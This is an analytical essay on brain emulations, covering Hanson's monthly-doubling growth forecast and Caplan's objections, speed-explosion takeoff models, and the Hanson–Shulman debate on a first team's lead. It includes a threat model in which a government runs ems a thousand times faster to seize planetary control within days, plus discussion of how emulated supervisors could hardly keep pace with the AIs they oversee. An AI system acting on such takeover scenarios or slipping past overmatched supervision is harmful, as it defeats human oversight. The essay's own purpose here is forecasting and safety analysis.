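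Delays caused by slow colleagues are different because an employer can replace the colleagues. Gwern points out that as software tools get faster, the person using them accounts for a growing share of the time a job takes, and eventually nearly all of it. At that point, anything faster that can use the tools even slightly better is worth having. Competition would therefore tend to remove humans from fast projects, leaving mainly physical delays such as construction and chemistry.

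### Where the monthly doubling comes from

The world economy now takes about 15 years to double, so the monthly doubling that Hanson expects would be roughly 180 times faster.

Part of Hanson's evidence is historical. His *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that hunting, farming and industry each had a steady growth rate, about a hundred times higher than the one before. *Brain emulation economies* (2015) gives rounded doubling times of 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. On those figures, growth sped up 250-fold at the first change and 67-fold at the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. *The Age of Em* gives a somewhat shorter range, a week to a month.

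Two jumps are little evidence for a third, and Hanson writes in his abstract only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another. Projecting the historical trend has also produced a forecast that failed. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* reported a median prediction that the economy would switch around 2025 to doubling every one or two years, though Hanson warned that the uncertainty was large.

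His other evidence is how quickly machines can make more machines. *Book Review*, Scott Alexander's review of the book, quotes his estimate that today's machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity, variety and value to the ones they contain. He also considers 3D printers that can print half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long to make, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks.

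Engineers can build more machines, but skilled people take decades to raise and train, so each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less to output. This shortage of workers keeps factories from doubling every few months. Emulations can be copied as fast as factories make hardware for them, so labour and machines can grow together. That is the main mechanism in *Brain emulation economies*, and it would work just as well if every emulation ran at human speed.

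*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* turns the argument into equations. In its simplest version, output depends on labour, computers and other capital, with exponents $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ that determine how much each contributes. General technology improves at rate $a$, the human population grows at rate $h$, and the price of computers falls at rate $q$. Steady growth is then

$$
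g_{\text{human labour}} = \frac{a + \alpha h + \gamma q}{1-\beta-\gamma}, \qquad
g_{\text{machine labour}} = \frac{a + (\alpha+\gamma)\,q}{1-\alpha-\beta-\gamma}
$$

Hanson uses $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.02$. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5% a year and computer prices halve every two years, which makes $q$ about 35%. With human labour, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. Once machines can do any human job at a competitive cost, it grows by 45% a year and doubles in 18 months.

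Nearly all of the extra growth in this model comes from machine labour getting cheaper as computer prices fall. If prices stop falling ($q = 0$), the second formula gives 4.3% again. If they halve every four years instead of two, the doubling time is about 2.8 years.

The model has no variable for speed. It counts machine labour by quantity, so an emulation that does a thousand times the work at a thousand times the price is equivalent to a thousand emulations.

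The model also doesn't produce a monthly doubling. When Hanson raises the three exponents by a fifth, the doubling time falls to a little under six months. When he reserves some jobs for humans, it rises to 27 months. He gets much faster growth if technology improves with experience, but tiny changes then greatly alter the result. Reducing the exponent for human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. The one-month figure therefore depends mostly on the historical pattern and the factory estimates.

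Hanson lists the speed of ems among the "myths" about growth and says it "should not much increase growth". Readers sometimes miss this. Alexander, for example, attributes the coming boom to the ability to copy skilled workers, "especially labor you can run at a thousand times human speed".

Speed could still matter in a way the model leaves out. An economy that doubles every month might need fast ems, even if their speed isn't enough to cause that growth. Before each doubling, somebody has to design the new factories, agree on where they go and train their staff. At human speed they would have a month to do this, while ems at 1,000× would have 83 subjective years.

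Fast growth may also create demand for fast ems. If the economy doubles every month, investors can expect their money to double each month too. Money spent at the start of a 417-day project would then have to return about 13,000 times the original sum, whereas money spent on a ten-hour project would have to return only slightly more than the original sum. Employers would therefore pay well for fast ems, even if the growth had begun without them.

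### Bottlenecks

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, calls the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". Writing for Econlib (2016), he argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth. Zoning rules alone might slow it, and even the friendliest government has plenty of other regulations. Natural resources and good locations are limited. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate, and in a later summary for Econlib he says the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month.

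Hanson replied that someone could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles may well have delayed those changes, but people eventually overcame them, and a city or nation that removed its obstacles first might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered that for the economy to double every month, people would have to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, since faster change runs into more of them. He thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the probability that ems would bring monthly doubling, and predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

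In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson writes that Caplan seems to accept that standard growth models predict much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. They disagree about whether such models still apply at these speeds. Caplan thinks Hanson has applied them mechanically to a situation they were never designed for.

Caplan's objection is like Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. If machine shops can reproduce in a month but a chip factory or a power station takes three years, the economy soon has all the machine shops it can use, and the supply of chips and power limits its growth. Hanson's factory figures cover machine-making in general, whereas ems need chips above all. History shows that economies can overcome bottlenecks, but after the start of farming they had thousands of years to do so. Still, a list of possible bottlenecks doesn't justify odds of a million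 to one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the later Econlib post, asked which part of the infrastructure no technology could ever double in a year, and the post contains no answer.

Another commenter asked Caplan what the ems would produce every month, and for whom. Hanson answered that they would mostly produce what ems need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and buildings. Much of the growth he forecasts is therefore growth in the number of ems, which wouldn't necessarily make any individual em richer.

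More recent forecasts of explosive growth from AI use the same mechanism. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes it as a loop in which capital produces output and output becomes more capital, with machines replacing the labour that would otherwise run short. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the result balances on a knife edge. If output is proportional to $K^{\alpha}$, where $K$ is all capital including the machine workers, and the economy reinvests a fixed share of its output, then

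$$
\text{growth rate of capital} \propto K^{\alpha-1}
$$

Growth stays constant only if $\alpha$ is exactly 1. If it is slightly lower, growth slows as capital accumulates, and if it is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit.

This is a strong objection to a boom that lasts forever, but Hanson suggests that the em era might last about ten doublings. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the growth rate after capital has doubled ten times is still half its initial value. If $\alpha$ is 0.77, the sum of the exponents in his own model, it falls to a fifth. An economy that began by doubling every month would then be doubling every five months, still far faster than economies have grown historically.

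Hanson has since stated the forecast more loosely. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he says the economy may double "every few months or faster" after a transition of about a decade.

### If emulations are slow or expensive

In the growth model behind Hanson's forecast, nobody builds machine workers until they cost less than the human wages they would save, and the economy keeps growing at 4.3% until then. At Binder's price, which is 40 to 200 times that of a senior knowledge worker, nobody would build them and the faster growth Hanson forecasts would not start.

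The world also has too few chips. A forecast that Binder uses puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. At 20,000 chips per emulation, all of them together could run 5,000 emulations. Running at 5× human speed, these would do the work of 25,000 people, about as many as one large company employs. Matching a billion workers would take 40,000 times as many chips.

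Making these emulations faster would change none of this, because a subjective hour would cost no less.

Suppose instead that a subjective hour became as cheap as Hanson assumes, but no em could run faster than 5×. Employers could still copy workers as fast as factories made hardware, so most of his argument would still hold, but the economy would be harder to run. If it doubled every month, an em would have at most five subjective months to learn a job before the economy doubled, and a 40-year career would span at least 96 doublings. Plans that now take a year would have to take a few subjective months. These difficulties might keep growth well below Hanson's rate, although nobody has estimated by how much.

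Binder expects AI that isn't based on any particular brain to arrive before emulations and to do the same work for far less money. The growth mechanism in Hanson's model works with any machine that can replace human workers, so an economic boom could begin without emulations. If emulations arrived later and were expensive, they would add little to it.

The chip forecast also gives some idea of how fast the hardware for such a boom can multiply. In it, the world's stock of AI computing power grows from 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 40 million a year later and 100 million the year after that. The stock therefore doubles every nine or ten months, partly because the chips themselves improve. Machine workers might eventually speed up the building of chip factories, but for ems to double monthly, their hardware would have to double about nine times as often as in the forecast.

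## How do assumed speedups affect arguments about takeoff?

Unlike human engineers, emulated engineers running on the chips they design would think faster with each new generation of chips, so they would design the next one in less time. Many arguments about takeoff, the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, start from this loop.

### The speed explosion

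The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the loop a "speed explosion". He separates it from the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, because either could happen without the other. His example comes from an article that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of subjective work. Researchers who start at human speed need two calendar years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes six months:

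$$
2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4\ \text{years}
$$

Mathematically, speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers points out that physics rules this out, but he thinks speed could still far exceed the human level in a short time. A ceiling on speed barely changes the date, because after ten doublings the researchers are past 1,000× and only 34 hours of the four years remain.

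A faster start shortens the series in proportion. Researchers who begin at 5× finish it in ten months, and those who begin at 100× finish in about 15 days.

All of these dates depend on the researchers doing nothing but thinking. A new chip also has to go through a factory and a round of tests. Suppose that 18 months of the original two years are thinking and six months are fabrication and testing, which take as long as ever. If the researchers start at speedup $s_0$, the first $N$ doublings take

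$$
T_N = \frac{3}{s_0}\left(1-\frac{1}{2^N}\right) + \frac{N}{2}\ \text{years}
$$

For researchers who start at human speed, this gives:

| Doublings | Speed reached | Total time if all the work is thinking | Total time with six months of fabrication each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4× | 3 years | 3.25 years |
| 5 | 32× | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 10 | 1,024× | 4.0 years | 8.0 years |
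| 20 | About 1 million× | 4.0 years | 13.0 years |

The total time no longer approaches a limit. The thinking still adds up to less than three years, but each doubling also takes six months that faster thinking can't shorten, so the pace levels off at two doublings a year. That is four times the original pace, the maximum under Amdahl's law when thinking is 75% of the work. The starting speed also matters much less. Ten doublings take 8 years from 1×, 5.6 years from 5× and just over 5 years from 100×.

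Faster thinking would speed up some fields more than others. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, expects that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time, while mathematicians depend almost entirely on thinking. He also notes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers limit the pace of work more than instruments do. Faster researchers would give investors more reason to pay for faster instruments and factories, but those would also take time to build.

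### Does each doubling take the same amount of thought?

The series also treats every doubling as equally hard. If each one takes $g$ times as much thought as the one before, and fabrication takes no time, the total becomes

$$
\frac{4}{2-g}\ \text{years, for } g < 2
$$

With $g = 1.5$, the four years become eight. With $g = 2$, every doubling takes two years, and the researchers have to keep thinking faster just to maintain that pace.

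Some early critics gave reasons to expect that doublings get harder. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, wrote that hardware progress had not sped up in proportion to the number of people working on it, though he asked whether anyone had figures. Sullivan (1998) added that engineers already use each generation of computers to design the next, so the loop had been running for decades and had produced steady exponential growth. Both points make $g = 1$ look optimistic, but neither determines $g$, because adding people or improving their design software is different from making them think faster.

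Yudkowsky (1998) answered that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it a plausible scenario. He still thought it understated what would happen, because it left out gains in intelligence. Hanson (1998) replied that the series might be too optimistic even as a lower bound.

The same kind of loop can run without anybody thinking faster. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the paper to which Chalmers traces the argument, modelled growing numbers of artificial researchers. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, compared with its original size. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys and $R$ the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

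$$
\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = A\,c
$$

Solomonoff chose $A$ so that the price of computing halves every four years when $c = 1$. Once machines have doubled the community, the price halves every two years. He supposed that machines equal to the whole human community would cost \$100 million and that \$10 million a year was spent on them. Under these assumptions, the equations give a community of infinite size after about 11 years. He took this to mean that the equations break down near that point, but he thought the community could easily grow a hundredfold in those 11 years. Solomonoff assumed that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, so Hanson's objection applies directly to his model.

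Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the weakest assumption that still produces infinite growth in a finite time. Suppose computers produce knowledge $W$ at a rate that depends on their power $V$. If each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, growth becomes infinite in a finite time. If power is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. Moravec found that $V = W^2$ is enough for infinite growth in a finite time and had trouble with the cases between $V = W$ and $V = W^2$, but any exponent above 1 is enough. As with the growth models in the previous section, the outcome depends on small changes in an exponent that nobody has measured.

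A further difficulty for emulations is that doubling a chip's arithmetic doesn't double an em's speed. At the growth rates given earlier, memory bandwidth doubles in about three years and the bandwidth of links between chips in about four. If the series starts from those doubling times, it takes six or eight years instead of four. Near the ceiling set by communication, even more bandwidth would not help, and the researchers would have to shorten the communication delays.

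By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected faster hardware to matter much in an intelligence explosion. Chip factories take too long to build, and processors had hardly become faster at step-by-step work since 2004. He expected an AI to get much quicker returns by improving its own software or spreading to existing computers.

### How large a lead would the first team have?

Better emulation software could also make ems cheaper or faster without a new factory. In November 2008, Hanson and Carl Shulman disagreed about how this would affect the first team to build an em. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange.

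Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" describes a race among dozens of investors. Most projects fail within a decade, and the others learn from them what to avoid. Eventually one project produces an emulation that is sane and cooperative. Hanson couldn't imagine many ways of building an emulation, so he expected the closest rivals to be no more than about a year behind.

The leader then tries to cut costs, which Hanson expected to be easy for the first several orders of magnitude and hard after that. It starts selling ems once they cost less, adjusted for speed, than the people they replace. Customers and regulators might take months or years to accept them, while the leader's methods leak. Its owners might make trillions, and its home country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but no single team takes over. Faster ems work on urgent projects, such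 as better chips and emulations, and help speed up the whole economy.

Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, thought this left out what the leader could do before selling anything. Once an em costs less than an engineer, the project can copy its best emulation engineers and is no longer short of experts, only of computers. Shulman wrote $s$ for the researcher-years spent so far on emulation design, $h$ for the project's hardware, and $e$ for the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

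$$
\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s)
$$

More research raises $e$, which puts more researchers to work on the same machines. Shulman argued that a project's progress would slow to a crawl with little hardware but could explode with ten times as much. The equation supports the slightly weaker claim that ten times as much hardware gets a project to each stage in a tenth of the time. Whether progress speeds up or levels off depends on how $e$ grows with $s$, which hardware doesn't change. Still, a team that makes ten years of progress in one year has a much better chance of finishing before its methods leak.

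Like Hanson's growth model, this equation has no separate term for speed. In Shulman's argument, speed matters because it lets an em learn an unfamiliar field before the project copies it. Ten subjective years of study take less than four days at 1,000× and five weeks at 100×. At 5× they take two years, which is longer than the whole lead Hanson allowed. In one comment Shulman imagined a hundred years of study in eight hours, which would need a speedup of about 110,000×. A project could avoid most of this study by scanning people who were already experts.

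His most alarming scenario also relied on speed. A government develops ems in secret, runs some of them a thousand or a million times faster than people, and extends its control over the planet after a few days. Work that takes two days at 1,000× would take more than a year at 5×, which could give rivals time to respond.

Hanson replied that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. The project could rent out an em that can design better ems, so using it for research costs the project the rent. Wealth from ems therefore gives the leader no special advantage in making cheaper ones. James Miller, an economist who also wrote for the debate, added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that nobody else could hire such researchers until the design leaked, and that selling them early would put the secret at risk. He also doubted that lenders could count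 on being repaid.

Hanson's point is a good one for an established market, where anyone can rent an em at the going rate. It is much weaker while one team holds the secret, because giving up rental income doesn't reduce how much research the team's ems do. The size of the team's lead therefore depends on how long the secret lasts and how many ems the team can run in that time.

Shulman expected a government to run many millions of copies at human speed. Binder's figures allow far fewer. At his prices, an em that costs as much as a senior knowledge worker needs 100 H100s. The 100 million H100-equivalents in the forecast for the end of 2027 could then run 1 million of them, and 1% of the chips could run 10,000. According to Binder, fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation, so even 10,000 emulated engineers working day and night would be an enormous advantage.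 At his actual estimate of what an em costs, 1% of the chips would run only 50, which at 5× human speed would do 250 years' work in a year.

Hanson also doubted that copies would stay loyal to one another, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman replied that a project could test its ems thoroughly and regularly reset them to saved states. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, he later argued that competition would favour groups of related ems whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Both of Shulman's arguments are about copying, so they would apply equally to slow ems.

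### Hardware overhang

An emulation needs a scan of a brain, a model of how neurons behave and change, and a computer. Whichever of these comes last determines how many emulations there are at first and how fast they run.

Miller described the case in which computer hardware is the last technology needed for emulation. As soon as an em becomes barely affordable, somebody will want the prestige of making the first. A group with \$300 million might rent spare capacity on \$3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours, and its em might run at 0.1×, taking ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. An em that slow and expensive would not threaten anyone's job. But everyone would know that cheaper ones were coming, so governments and companies would have years to prepare or to start racing one another.

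If the scan or the model is the last part of emulation to be ready, computers will have kept improving in the meantime. Writers on AI call the resulting surplus of computing power a hardware overhang. Salamon (2011) argues, for AI in general, that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run AIs at far more than human speed by the time the software is written.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) argue in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* that computing power to match the brain will be cheap within a few decades and that the software will probably follow within another two, so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. If software is the bottleneck, as in the title, each year of delay increases the computing power available when the software arrives. A person who expects AI to come late therefore has a reason to expect it to come suddenly. For the same reason,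 anyone who fears a sudden arrival of ems has a reason to want faster progress on scanning while computing is still expensive.

A hardware overhang makes it easier to run many emulations than to run one faster. If computing becomes 1,000 times cheaper than it needs to be, the budget for one emulation at human speed pays for 1,000 of them. The same budget can run one emulation at 1,000 times human speed only if the processors can also exchange spikes fast enough, and cheaper chips don't raise the speed limit set by communication.

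Present estimates suggest that scanning and modelling will be ready later than the computing hardware. The supercomputer El Capitan already has enough memory to hold a human emulation, but Binder calculates that scanning a human brain with electron microscopes at today's speed would take about 190,000 microscope-years. The most advanced simulation of a whole animal, a tiny worm, moves realistically but can't learn. Schons guesses that the first human emulation might appear in the late 2040s if things go well, with an error of 20 to 50 years.

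The size of the overhang by then depends on which price trend one extends. If the present price of \$24,000 to \$73,000 per subjective hour falls tenfold every four years, the rate used earlier for arithmetic, it will be between 8 and 23 cents after 22 years, and ems will be cheap enough to arrive in vast numbers. If the price falls only as fast as chip memory bandwidth has grown, it will be between \$140 and \$410, about what a skilled person costs per hour. The second trend is probably closer for an emulation, which would leave little overhang.

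Binder, however, expects advanced AI to arrive first and help finish the scanning and modelling. If that happened soon, ems would have to run on something like the chips in the 2027 forecast, which could run at most 5,000 of them. Ems would also compete with AI for those chips. The 20,000 H100s that run one em could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Ems would then be few and slow, even though computing power was not the last obstacle to be overcome.

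A slow start might not last long, however. Yudkowsky notes that the more hardware a slow mind occupies, the more its owners gain from any improvement in its software. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain's useful work is 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 300 times less than the five-compartment emulation performs. If engineers could remove most of that difference after the first em was running, its cost might fall a hundredfold without any new chips.

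Binder thinks distillation might do this, which means training a smaller neural network to behave as the emulation does. He is fairly hopeful about copying a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but much less hopeful about copying months or years of thought, because the network might need training examples that long. At 5× speed, an emulation takes more than two months to produce one subjective year of examples.

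### Running trusted people at high speed

Fast emulations might also help people survive a takeoff. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discusses the worry that the transition could be too quick for humans to deliberate about or supervise. One proposal is to copy people everyone trusts and run the copies at high speed while the danger lasts. In a one-month crisis, a team running at 1,000× would have 83 subjective years to study the problem.

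The most important objection in Binder's essay is that the ems would arrive too late. By late 2026, AI systems were already doing a growing share of AI research, and nobody had emulated even a fly. Binder's schedule for the first human emulation assumes superintelligent help and still allows 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons change over time, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and another 2 to 4 months to scan a person.

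His second objection is that the speedup would be small. At 5×, an em would have five subjective months to respond to a month-long crisis, but several ordinary people with good AI assistants might use the month just as well. His third objection is that each subjective hour would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of the same person's work.

He also doubts that the copies would deserve the trust. Drugs and small genetic differences can alter a person's mood, memory and judgement, so a slightly wrong model of how neurons learn might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". Engineers can inspect and test an AI model more thoroughly than they could an emulated brain. Even a perfect copy of a good person might not stay good in such strange circumstances, and the scan would kill the original.

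If engineers built a machine like the one Kauth and colleagues designed, and ems could run at 100×, the objection about speed would fail. Each em would experience more than eight years in a month, long enough to master a field and write several books about it.

The objection about timing would stand, because a faster computer doesn't make neurons mature sooner or microscopes scan faster. The ems would be useful only if something delayed the crisis until they were ready, such as a worldwide halt to AI development. Binder considers a halt that has a constant chance of collapsing, about one in twelve each month. It would have about a 37% chance of surviving the year needed to build an em, and if it did, it would last another year on average. In that year an em would have five subjective years at 5× and a hundred at 100×. A high speed therefore makes the halt far more valuable if it lasts, but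 doesn't make it more likely to last. Binder's rough guess is that there is about a 1% chance that such a halt would happen and ems would be useful.

Cost is less of an obstacle than the comparison with wages suggests. At the prices worked out earlier, an em at 100× needs 1.2 million H100s and costs \$2.4 million an hour, or about \$1.8 billion for the month. A government that believed the danger was real could pay that for one adviser, and perhaps for ten. But ten would need 12 million H100s, or 30% of the forecast world stock for the end of 2026. The proposal might therefore provide a small group of trusted advisers, but not a large workforce.

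The council would still struggle to keep up with the AIs it was supposed to supervise. Language models a few chip generations ago wrote at close to human reading speed, so an em at 100× might follow the output of about a hundred of them. The chips that ran that em could instead run 75,000 to 150,000 AI models, and faster hardware might speed up the AIs too. The em would have to rely on samples and summaries, much as a human supervisor would.

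Higher speed would make it faster to test whether the copy was sound. Checking that an em remains itself over ten subjective years takes two calendar years at 5× but only five weeks at 100×. Mistakes in the copy would also have more subjective time to do damage. An em whose neurons learned by slightly wrong rules would live with them for eight subjective years in one month at 100×. Shulman's suggestion of returning ems to a saved state would limit the drift, but each restored copy would know only what its predecessor had written down about the crisis.
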